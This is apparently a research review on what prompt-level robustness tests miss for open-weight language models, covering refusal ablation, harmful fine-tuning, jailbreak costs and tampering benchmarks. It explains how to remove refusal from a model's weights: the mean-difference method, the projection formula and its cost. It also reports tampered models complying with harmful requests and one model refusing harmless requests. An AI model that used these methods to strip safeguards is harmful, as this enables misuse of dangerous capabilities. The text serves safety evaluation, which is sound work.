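# What prompt-level robustness tests show about AI models whose weights can be edited

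## Refusal training, prompt attacks and access to weights

A large language model is a program that continues text, and nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them as open-weight models that anyone can download, run and change. Before a release, both kinds of developer usually test safety in much the same way, by sending the model harmful requests, plain or disguised, and counting how often it complies. In these prompt-level tests, the attacker controls only the text and cannot change the model.

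Suppose a model declines nearly every harmful request in testing, and the developer publishes its weights along with the test results. Someone downloads the weights, trains the model a little further on examples of answers that comply with harmful requests, and finds that it now answers the requests it used to decline. The developer's results were accurate, but they described the original model. How much can anyone infer from them about the altered copy?

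In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. They used these methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Before unlearning, the model got 70% of the questions right on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge. After the method that did best overall, it got 26%, about what guessing would give. The strongest prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, which on its own would suggest that the knowledge was gone. But the strongest form of tampering, meaning a change to the weights or internal activations that undoes a safeguard, raised it to 66%.

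The safeguard in that experiment was the model's lack of knowledge rather than refusal training, but the gap between prompt tests and weight-tampering tests poses the same problem. The problem also arises outside the laboratory. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported safety testing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

### Weights, activations and refusals

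A model splits a prompt into short pieces called tokens, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the lists with its own tables of weights and passes on the results, which are called activations. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The model computes new activations for each prompt using the same weights.

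A prompt can change a model's behaviour only through the activations it produces. Someone who has the weights can also overwrite them, or alter the activations directly while the model is running.

After its main training on vast amounts of text, a model does not reliably refuse harmful requests. In refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or scores the model's own replies and rewards the refusals, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until refusal becomes the more likely response. This changes whether the model will share what it learned earlier about pathogens or software flaws, but most of that knowledge remains in the weights.

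Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples. For each batch of examples, the algorithm measures how far the model's predictions were from the desired text, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The new weights are *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*), where *w* is the current weights, *L* is the error, ∇*L* is its slope with respect to the weights, and *η* is the step size. The procedure is the same whatever the examples contain, so it can train a model to refuse and later train the same model to stop refusing.

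A developer who adapts a model to a harmless task can also weaken its safeguards, including its refusals, as a side effect. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish this accidental tampering from malicious tampering.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computer memory. Low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, avoid most of that memory use. For a layer with a table of weights *W*, the user leaves *W* unchanged and trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The layer then computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while a *B* with 10 columns and an *A* with 10 rows hold 20,000 in total, or 2% as many. However, *BA* can express only fairly simple changes to *W*.

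Simple changes to a model's weights are often enough to undo its safeguards. In Che and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning aimed at the suppressed knowledge was especially effective at restoring it, with or without adapters, and tampering took less computation than the best prompt attacks. Hossain and colleagues list adapters among the methods that have made tampering accessible, along with refusal ablation, which removes the internal direction that carries refusal in a model.

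### Three levels of access

What an attacker can do, and which safeguards still stand in the way, depends on how much of the model the attacker can reach.

| Access | What the attacker can change | Safeguards that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The text that goes into the model | Refusal training, input and output filters, monitoring, account bans, updates, withdrawal of the model |
| A provider's fine-tuning service | The text and, through uploaded examples, the weights | Screening of the examples, filters, monitoring, bans, withdrawal; refusal training may weaken |
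| Full weights | The text, the activations and the weights | Only what training put into the weights, for as long as it withstands tampering |

An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot can only send it text. Attackers with this access look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the model's refusals. People write some jailbreaks by hand and use programs to find others. Che and colleagues tried both kinds. In one of their automated methods, a language model keeps revising a prompt until it works. In others, an algorithm searches for strings of tokens that make the target model more likely to comply. Some of these searches require access to the weights, although they produce only text.

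Refusal training is only one of the obstacles to misusing a hosted model. The provider can also filter requests and answers, search conversation logs for patterns of misuse, and close accounts. When somebody reports a new jailbreak, the provider can patch the system for every user at once. As a last resort, it can take the model offline. A prompt-level test of the model alone can therefore make a hosted service look less safe than it is, since the filters may catch what the model lets through.

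Some providers offer a fine-tuning service for their closed models. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy on them and runs it on its own machines, so the customer never receives the weights. This access is enough to damage refusal training. Che and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model.

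The provider can still respond, because it controls both the training and the finished copy. It can reject suspicious examples, mix in safety training, or repair the copy afterwards, and its filters and account bans continue to work. Screening can miss some attacks, though. Hossain and colleagues describe attacks that hide a small share of harmful material among innocent examples, or that plant a behaviour which appears only later. Attackers with open weights don't need such disguises, because nobody inspects their examples.

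**Full weights.** People who have a model's weights can run it privately, adapt it, and rely on a version that no provider will change. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. But once someone downloads them, the developer no longer controls that copy of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, filters and user bans all "require control over access to the model", and that nobody can apply them universally once the weights are public. A developer can ship a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave it switched off.

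Once the weights are released, the developer also loses the ability to recall the model. Copies will keep circulating on private machines even if the developer deletes the original files, and people who prefer the old version can ignore a later patch. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" where a model has dangerous capabilities. The only remaining safeguards are those trained into the weights, and AISI judges that one of these, refusal training, is often easy to reverse.

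Someone who steals a closed model's weights can edit and run them as if the company had published them, and the company's filters protect only the copy it still hosts. Che and colleagues list leaked models alongside open ones as targets for tampering. Whether prompt-level results describe the real danger of a closed model therefore depends partly on how well the company secures its weights. A thief may keep the weights private, though, whereas a published model is available to everyone at once.

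### Four measures

Most experiments on tampering report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given attack. The rate depends on which requests the testers chose and what they counted as compliance. A rambling answer with nothing usable in it may count as a success under a crude rule.

StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader that scores each reply from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Hossain and colleagues chose it as their main measure of harm because its grader agrees closely with human judges. It agrees less closely with other safety tests. When they tampered with models, increases in StrongREJECT scores correlated with increases on three other benchmarks at between 0.54 and 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, so results can depend somewhat on which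 benchmark is used.

WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test from the opening example, uses its questions as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. A score near 25% after unlearning suggests that the model can no longer draw on the knowledge, but a jump after slight tampering suggests that the knowledge was never removed. The test measures whether a model recognises right answers, not whether it could guide someone through laboratory work.

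MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning, not harmfulness. Researchers use it to check that a tampered model still works, because careless tampering can leave a model that complies with every request but retains little knowledge. Hossain and colleagues therefore considered only attacks that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10% of its original value, so a model that began at 50% had to keep at least 45%. They used a sample of 560 questions to save computation. To check this shortcut, they looked at cases where the MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or more. Scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of those cases.

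### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The stakes of removing a model's safeguards depend on what the model can then do, and by late 2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which compares models over time. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

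The lag grows until the next open release, so it depends on the day of measurement. For Kimi, it was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November. Raschka also counts only models that the public can use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found a similar average lag of four months since January.

The lag looks somewhat longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models in October 2026 on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber skills. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, just below two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Claude Mythos Preview at 165. By then, the leading closed models had reached 171. Mantell and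 Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

AISI had earlier estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, using GLM-5.2, the previous model in the same series. The lower figure came from 70 short tasks and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. In 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months. Since AISI and Epoch AI used different tests on different models, their figures do not show that the lag has begun to grow again. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar skills become available without the same safeguards.

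Attackers hardly need to edit the weights of some open-weight models to get past their safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found other open-weight models' safeguards easy to get past. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get around the refusal. Prompt-level tests are enough to show that models like these are a concern. A good result can be misleading for an open-weight model, because it doesn't show whether the safeguards would survive changes to the weights.

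## How refusal is removed from a model's weights

Anyone with a model's weights has two main ways to stop it from refusing. They can find and delete the pattern in its activations that produces refusal, or fine-tune the model on new examples. Both methods take little compute and leave most of the model's knowledge intact.

### Refusal as a direction

A model's activations for one token are a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern across the list, and activations can contain more or less of it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models depended largely on one such direction. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 billion and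 72 billion weights.

To find the direction, the researchers ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They then tested whether the direction caused refusals or only accompanied them. Removing it largely stopped refusals in models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made models refuse harmless instructions too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

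The removal is a short calculation. Let *h* be the activations and *r* the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1. The dot product *r*·*h* multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results, which measures how much of *r* there is in *h*. Refusal ablation subtracts exactly that much:

*h*′ = *h* − *r*(*r*·*h*)

Suppose the lists had only two numbers, with *r* = (0.6, 0.8), and a harmful request produced *h* = (2, 1). Then *r*·*h* = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2*r* = (1.2, 1.6) from *h* leaves *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of *h*′ with *r* is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so none of the refusal direction remains. If a harmless request had produced (0.8, −0.6), ablation would not change it. The later layers would then receive the same activations for both requests, with no signal left to trigger a refusal of the harmful one.

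An editor can do this subtraction while the model runs or build it into the weights. If a table of weights *W* turns an input *x* into the output *Wx*, the editor replaces *W* with *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*), where *r*ᵀ is *r* written as a row. The new output is *Wx* − *r*(*r*·*Wx*), which is the same projection as before. Once the editor has changed every table that feeds the model's running activations, the direction can no longer appear in those activations, and the model needs no extra step when it runs.

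The edit is even simpler than a low-rank adapter, since the change to each table is one column multiplied by one row. This means 2,000 numbers describe the change to a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The edit requires no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a model with 70 billion weights at less than $5.

The edited Qwen models fulfilled between 78% and 84% of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, compared with 7% to 10% before the edit. The edited Llama 2 7B fulfilled 23% with its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, and 80% without it. Someone who runs the model privately can leave the system prompt out, so the higher figure is the relevant one for an open-weight model.

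More recent tests have produced similar results. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that ablation raised the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 5–13% to 85–97% across three sets of harmful requests. A text-only trick, writing the first few words of the model's answer for it, raised the rate only to 10–20%. The ablation figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried up to 96 edited versions of the model and counted a request as fulfilled if any version complied.

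Some prompt attacks also seem to act on the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues made Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests by adding a string of apparently meaningless text. The string lowered activation along the refusal direction to about the level that harmless requests produce, while random strings of the same length left it high. This result comes from one string and one model, but it suggests why a prompt test can miss the danger of weight editing. Even if testers find no text that suppresses the direction, an editor can still delete it for every request at once.

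### What ablation leaves intact

Deleting one direction from a space with thousands of dimensions leaves nearly all the others available. Arditi and colleagues also compared many candidate directions and kept one that controlled refusal while changing the model's other behaviour very little. After the edit, Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

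TruthfulQA scores fell more consistently; Llama 3 70B's dropped from 61.8% to 59.5%. The test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss, so some change is unsurprising. Part of the loss comes from imprecision in finding the direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found the direction with an optimisation algorithm that penalised changes to harmless answers. On Gemma 2 9B, ablating an averaged direction cut the TruthfulQA score from 61.1% to 52.8%, while ablating theirs cut it to 56.7%.

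Ablation can have other side effects that ordinary benchmarks miss. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave two original models and their ablated copies the same briefings on 60 Warsaw-listed companies and had them predict each week whether a share would rise or fall. The original models never refused the task, but the ablated Gemma model still predicted rises 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the ablated Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Both ablated models followed the task's format almost perfectly. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen, so it is hard to predict how an edit will affect a model's judgement.

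The ablated Gemma copy also came with an outdated template for formatting prompts, which garbled its instructions. Fafuła discarded those results and reran the model with the original template. People who compare a downloaded copy with its original may therefore be measuring the effects of other differences as well as the change to its weights.

### Is there really only one direction?

Later work has complicated the 2024 account. Wollschläger and colleagues found cone-shaped regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in which each one's share is zero or positive. The researchers also found separate directions that control refusal largely independently of each other. Directions at right angles are not necessarily independent, because removing one from an early layer can change how much of another appears in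 later layers.

A model may also have different directions for different kinds of refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed one for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crime, questions with missing information, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, most pairs in Gemma 2 9B scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more context.

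Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities. This offers little reassurance to someone assessing an open-weight release, because most of the remaining refusals don't protect against misuse. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories also suppressed refusal broadly.

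Newer models might be harder to edit if refusal training now spreads refusal more widely, and the developer of one removal method says they are harder to edit. Young (2026) tested this in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* on five pairs of older and newer models, using 972 harmful requests. After refusal directions were removed, the newer model in each pair retained between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one. With a method that adjusts the weights by optimisation instead of looking for a direction, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more.

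Only one of the increases, in the OLMo family, clearly exceeded the variation that Young expected between repeated runs. In the Gemma pair, the newer model kept more refusals only on requests for malicious code, and the result reversed on the public test sets. Every edit used the same limited search for good settings, so an attacker who searched longer might remove more refusals. Some newer models seem to resist a quick edit better, but a buyer or regulator could not infer this from a model's release date.

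### Why a few training examples are enough

Fine-tuning removes refusals without anyone having to find which weights produce them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which cost less than $0.20. They sent the model 330 other harmful requests from 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The share of answers scored 5 rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after. For Llama 2 7B, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty.

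Ten examples can change which of a model's existing responses is most likely, though they cannot teach it about 11 kinds of crime. The model can already give helpful answers, as it does for harmless requests, and it learned about the harmful subjects in its main training. The examples all show compliance, so each weight update pushes the model towards complying, and the change carries over to requests that the examples never mentioned. The ten-example attack on Llama 2 took only five updates. Qi and colleagues concluded that refusal training makes "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

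Another of their experiments supports this more directly. They trained the models on ten harmless examples to adopt an obedient persona and carry out innocuous instructions. Harmful answers then rose from 0% to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama 2. The tests used the same persona, but before the training it had not made either model comply with harmful requests. Since the examples were harmless, the content of the harmful answers must have come from what the models already knew. None of the screening tools the researchers tried flagged the examples.

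In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, cited by Arditi and colleagues, further training made a model less toxic, and rescaling a small number of weights undid the change. Kuo and colleagues argue that attackers often fine-tune a model to remove refusals rather than to teach it new harmful skills, because it already has much of the relevant knowledge. An attacker may still want to add specialised knowledge, but that is a different and usually larger job.

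Qi and colleagues also measured how much harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of harmful answers rose from about 5% to 32% with one collection and 24% with the other. In Llama 2 it rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19%, depending on the data. The researchers suggest that training on a new task can overwrite earlier learning, as often happens in neural networks, and that training a model to follow instructions may conflict with training it to refuse some of them.

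Mixing safety examples into the new data helped, but it did not restore the model's original level of safety. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, it lowered the rate from 32% to about 20%.

Fine-tuning can remove refusal from recent models too. For each of the 21 open-weight models in their main comparison, Hossain and colleagues found at least one highly effective form of tampering that left the model's general abilities largely intact.

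### Measuring the safety gap

A high compliance rate is weak evidence of danger if the model lacks useful knowledge. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied the rate at which a model complied with open-ended dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and cyber attacks by its accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. The safety gap is the difference between this product before and after someone removes the model's safeguards.

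The WMDP questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers counted whichever option (A, B, C or D) had the highest probability as the model's answer, so that a refusal could not hide a model's knowledge. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed safeguards by ablation, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, and by fine-tuning on harmless ones.

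The original Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 73% of the biology questions correctly but complied with almost none of the dangerous requests, so its score was 0.73 × 0.00 = 0. After ablation, its accuracy was 74% and its compliance 98%, for a score of 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73. Ablation added no knowledge, and the whole gap between the two scores came from compliance. The table gives the same biology calculation for each model the researchers managed to ablate, with gaps calculated before rounding.

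| Model | Score of the original | Score after ablation | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

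The results from Dombrowski and colleagues only loosely support their conclusion that the gap between a model's scores before and after ablation widens as models grow. Among the Llama models, the gap is widest at 8 billion weights, because both 70-billion models complied with more of the dangerous requests before ablation. In the Qwen family, the gap widens partly because the larger originals refuse more. The score after ablation follows size more closely, rising in both families and levelling off a little above 0.8. It also better indicates what an attacker could obtain, since a small gap can mean that the original was already unsafe.

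The researchers could not ablate the 405-billion-parameter model with their equipment, but they fine-tuned it on the harmful examples. Its score rose by 0.65, from 0.03 to 0.68, while the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose by 0.53 after the same fine-tuning. The smallest Qwen model was an exception. The researchers found no suitable refusal direction in it, and fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered its compliance from 74%.

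Even harmless fine-tuning weakened refusal. After training on 50 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 74% of the dangerous biology questions. Since the examples included refusals, lack of practice at refusing can't fully explain the result. All the kinds of fine-tuning also tended to lower the models' accuracy on trivia questions, often by 10 to 30 percentage points, while ablation hardly affected it.

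The product is only a rough measure of danger, since a model that guessed at random but complied with everything would still score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that it may overstate what a model with its refusals removed can do, if the model answers dangerous questions worse than the harmless ones in the test. Removing refusals makes a model's skills available but does little to improve them. In a test Young cites, ablation raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

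### Stripped models in circulation

Attackers do not have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news outlet Transformer, that in July Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Many were still there in November. The count covers uploads, so it may include several versions of the same model, and it does not show how many people used the models.

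A label also does not prove that the removal worked. Uploaders often count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as apologies. Young cites one informal comparison in which this method found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests, while a language model acting as judge found more than 33. In Young's own tests, the two methods agreed on average but differed by about 7 percentage points for a typical model.

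Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. They do not rule out a model that will answer anything but has no stated criminal purpose. In early October the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had explicitly marketed for offensive cyber operations. Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed that one and not the others.

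People who make or study such models disagree about how much the platform should restrict. The developer of one removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine", and that stripping a model does not mean anyone will misuse it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards on their own, but distinguishes that from distributing the results to everyone. Taking models down would hinder people who lack the skill or patience to edit a model, but would not stop a capable attacker who has the original weights. How useful that is depends on what the model can do. In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, which Stokel-Walker also reports, the model complied with every harmful request in one set once its safeguards were removed. In separate tests, it produced working exploits for known browser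 vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts.

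## What a prompt-level test establishes and what it fails to predict

A developer who tests a model with prompts learns how that copy answered those prompts. Attackers can write other prompts, and if they have the weights, they can also change the model. A short inequality separates these two sources of uncertainty and shows which one more prompt testing can reduce.

### The search gap and the access gap

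Let *h*(*M*, *p*) be the harmfulness of the answer that model *M* gives to prompt *p*, on a scale such as StrongREJECT's. Let *T* be the set of prompts the testers tried, *P* the set of all possible prompts, and *E* the set of edits an attacker can afford, including the option of leaving the model alone. Then:

max{*h*(*M*, *p*): *p* in *T*} ≤ max{*h*(*M*, *p*): *p* in *P*} ≤ max{*h*(*e*(*M*), *p*): *e* in *E*, *p* in *P*}

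The worst result that testers find can be no worse than the worst result over all possible prompts, because the testers' prompts are among them. The worst result over all prompts, in turn, can be no worse than the worst result over all prompts and all edits an attacker has the resources to make, because an attacker with the weights can choose not to edit them.

The search gap is the difference between what the testers found and what some untried prompt could achieve. More and better prompt testing narrows it, but nobody can close it by trying every prompt. Che and colleagues point out that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, such strings.

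The access gap is the extra harm an attacker can obtain by editing the model, beyond what prompting allows. Prompt testing does not measure this gap, because even a complete search over prompts would find only the maximum harm obtainable by prompting, which is the middle term of the inequality.

For Che and colleagues' best unlearned model, prompts reached 28% and tampering reached 66%. Each figure is a lower limit on the worst case for that type of attack. The 38-point difference is only an estimate of the access gap, because an undiscovered prompt might do better than 28%.

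*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If neither is limited, the risk from tampering is high for every model and doesn't distinguish one from another. A useful claim about tampering therefore has to state how much fine-tuning and data the attacker can use.

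### Zero failures in 3,000 prompts

Suppose testers draw 3,000 prompts at random from users' requests, and the model handles every one safely. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. The rule of three gives this limit as about 3/*n* for *n* trials without a failure.

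This limit holds for that model and for prompts drawn in the same way. It also applies to an average, so a service that handles 10 million requests a day could stay within it and still give 10,000 bad answers daily.

If one prompt in 10 million gets past a model's refusals, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 0.03% chance of including it. But attackers don't choose prompts at random, and one who finds that prompt can use it every time and post it online for others. A model can therefore have a very low failure rate even if its worst case is as bad as the scale allows.

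Editing the weights produces a different model from the one tested in the 3,000 trials, so the limit does not apply to the edited copy. For example, the low compliance rates that Arditi and colleagues measured before refusal ablation did not predict how high the rates would be afterwards.

Smaller changes can also invalidate a result. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that changing only the system prompt, in ways unrelated to safety, substantially shifted a model's resistance to the same jailbreak. It concludes that one test under default conditions is not enough to characterise a model. A company that hosts a model can at least test it with the system prompts it uses, but people who run their own copy can write any system prompt they like.

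### Claims that prompt tests can support

Prompt tests work well for assessing how an unmodified model behaves with ordinary users. Most failures in everyday use involve no attack, and a random sample of realistic requests measures them directly. Developers can use the same sample to compare two versions of a model or to check that an update has not made refusals less reliable. For an open-weight model, the results also apply to people who download it and run it as published.

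In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) distinguish average-case safety from worst-case security. The first concerns ordinary users, including those who might accidentally weaken a safeguard while adapting a model, and the second concerns adversaries trying to remove it. Testing an open-weight model on a sample of prompts supports only part of the average-case claim, because even users who fine-tune the model for a harmless purpose change the weights that were tested.

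Prompt tests can also support claims about attackers when a company hosts the model and accepts only text. The search gap remains, but testers can measure how hard it is to find a working jailbreak, and that difficulty matters because the company can notice repeated attempts and close the account. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

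The effort needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the type of request. Davies, who works at AISI, reports that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so more capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to companies' work on safeguards.

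FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, measured the difficulty in money. It ran several hundred thousand prompts against four hosted models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyber attacks. Finding one cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain, and $24 for cyber alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

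FAR.AI calls the higher figure "not a certificate of safety". It withheld some attacks, and its estimates are for an attacker who makes little effort. Expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. The figures still help someone deciding whether to rely on a hosted service, because they give a cost and the kind of attack it applies to.

A low jailbreak rate for a standard model doesn't show that fine-tuned copies will resist jailbreaks too, so a company that lets customers fine-tune its model needs to test that service separately. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) trained models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to respond to particular jailbreaks, using the fine-tuning services offered for those models. Their most effective version brought harmfulness scores close to the maximum, even where the provider screened the training examples.

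### What a bounded certificate looks like

Security claims can be useful without covering every attack, as long as they state their limits. Qi, Wei and colleagues give the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) also specifies that the attack is on the door and front face. According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers work on the safe, the clock runs only while they are using their tools, and they succeed if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches.

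A shop owner whose alarm brings the police in ten minutes can decide that the rating is good enough, while one who leaves the building empty all weekend can see that it isn't. Both can also see that the rating does not cover a burglar who cuts through the back.

A statement that a model refused 99% of harmful requests leaves out who the attackers were, what methods they used, how long they had and what system prompt they faced. Results in expert hours or dollars are more informative because they measure the effort an attack takes. But they cover only attacks made through prompts, and people with the weights can bypass the model's safeguards by editing the weights instead.

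A similar rating for tampering would have to specify which kinds of edits the testers tried, how much computing power and data they used, and how useful the model had to remain afterwards. Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend that developers limit their claims in this way and test thoroughly within those limits. A general claim of durability would have to hold against every possible change to the weights, including changes that nobody has tried yet.

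Resisting attack for a limited time protects a model less than it protects a safe, because burglars risk being interrupted, while someone with a downloaded model can work on it privately for months. Opening one safe also doesn't open any others, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single modified model can spread to many users, so only the first attacker has to do the work. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. It recommends more cautious capability limits for open-weight releases than for hosted ones, because the developer has few ways to contain misuse after release.

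### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how far prompt and tampering results can differ. For each of eight unlearning methods, they saved eight versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from successive stages of training. A model released by the developers of a method called TAR brought the total to 65.

Five of the 11 attacks on each version changed only the prompt. Three were token searches, two guided by the model's weights and one by the probability the model assigned to the text. In the fourth, a language model repeatedly revised the prompt, and the fifth used text written by a person.

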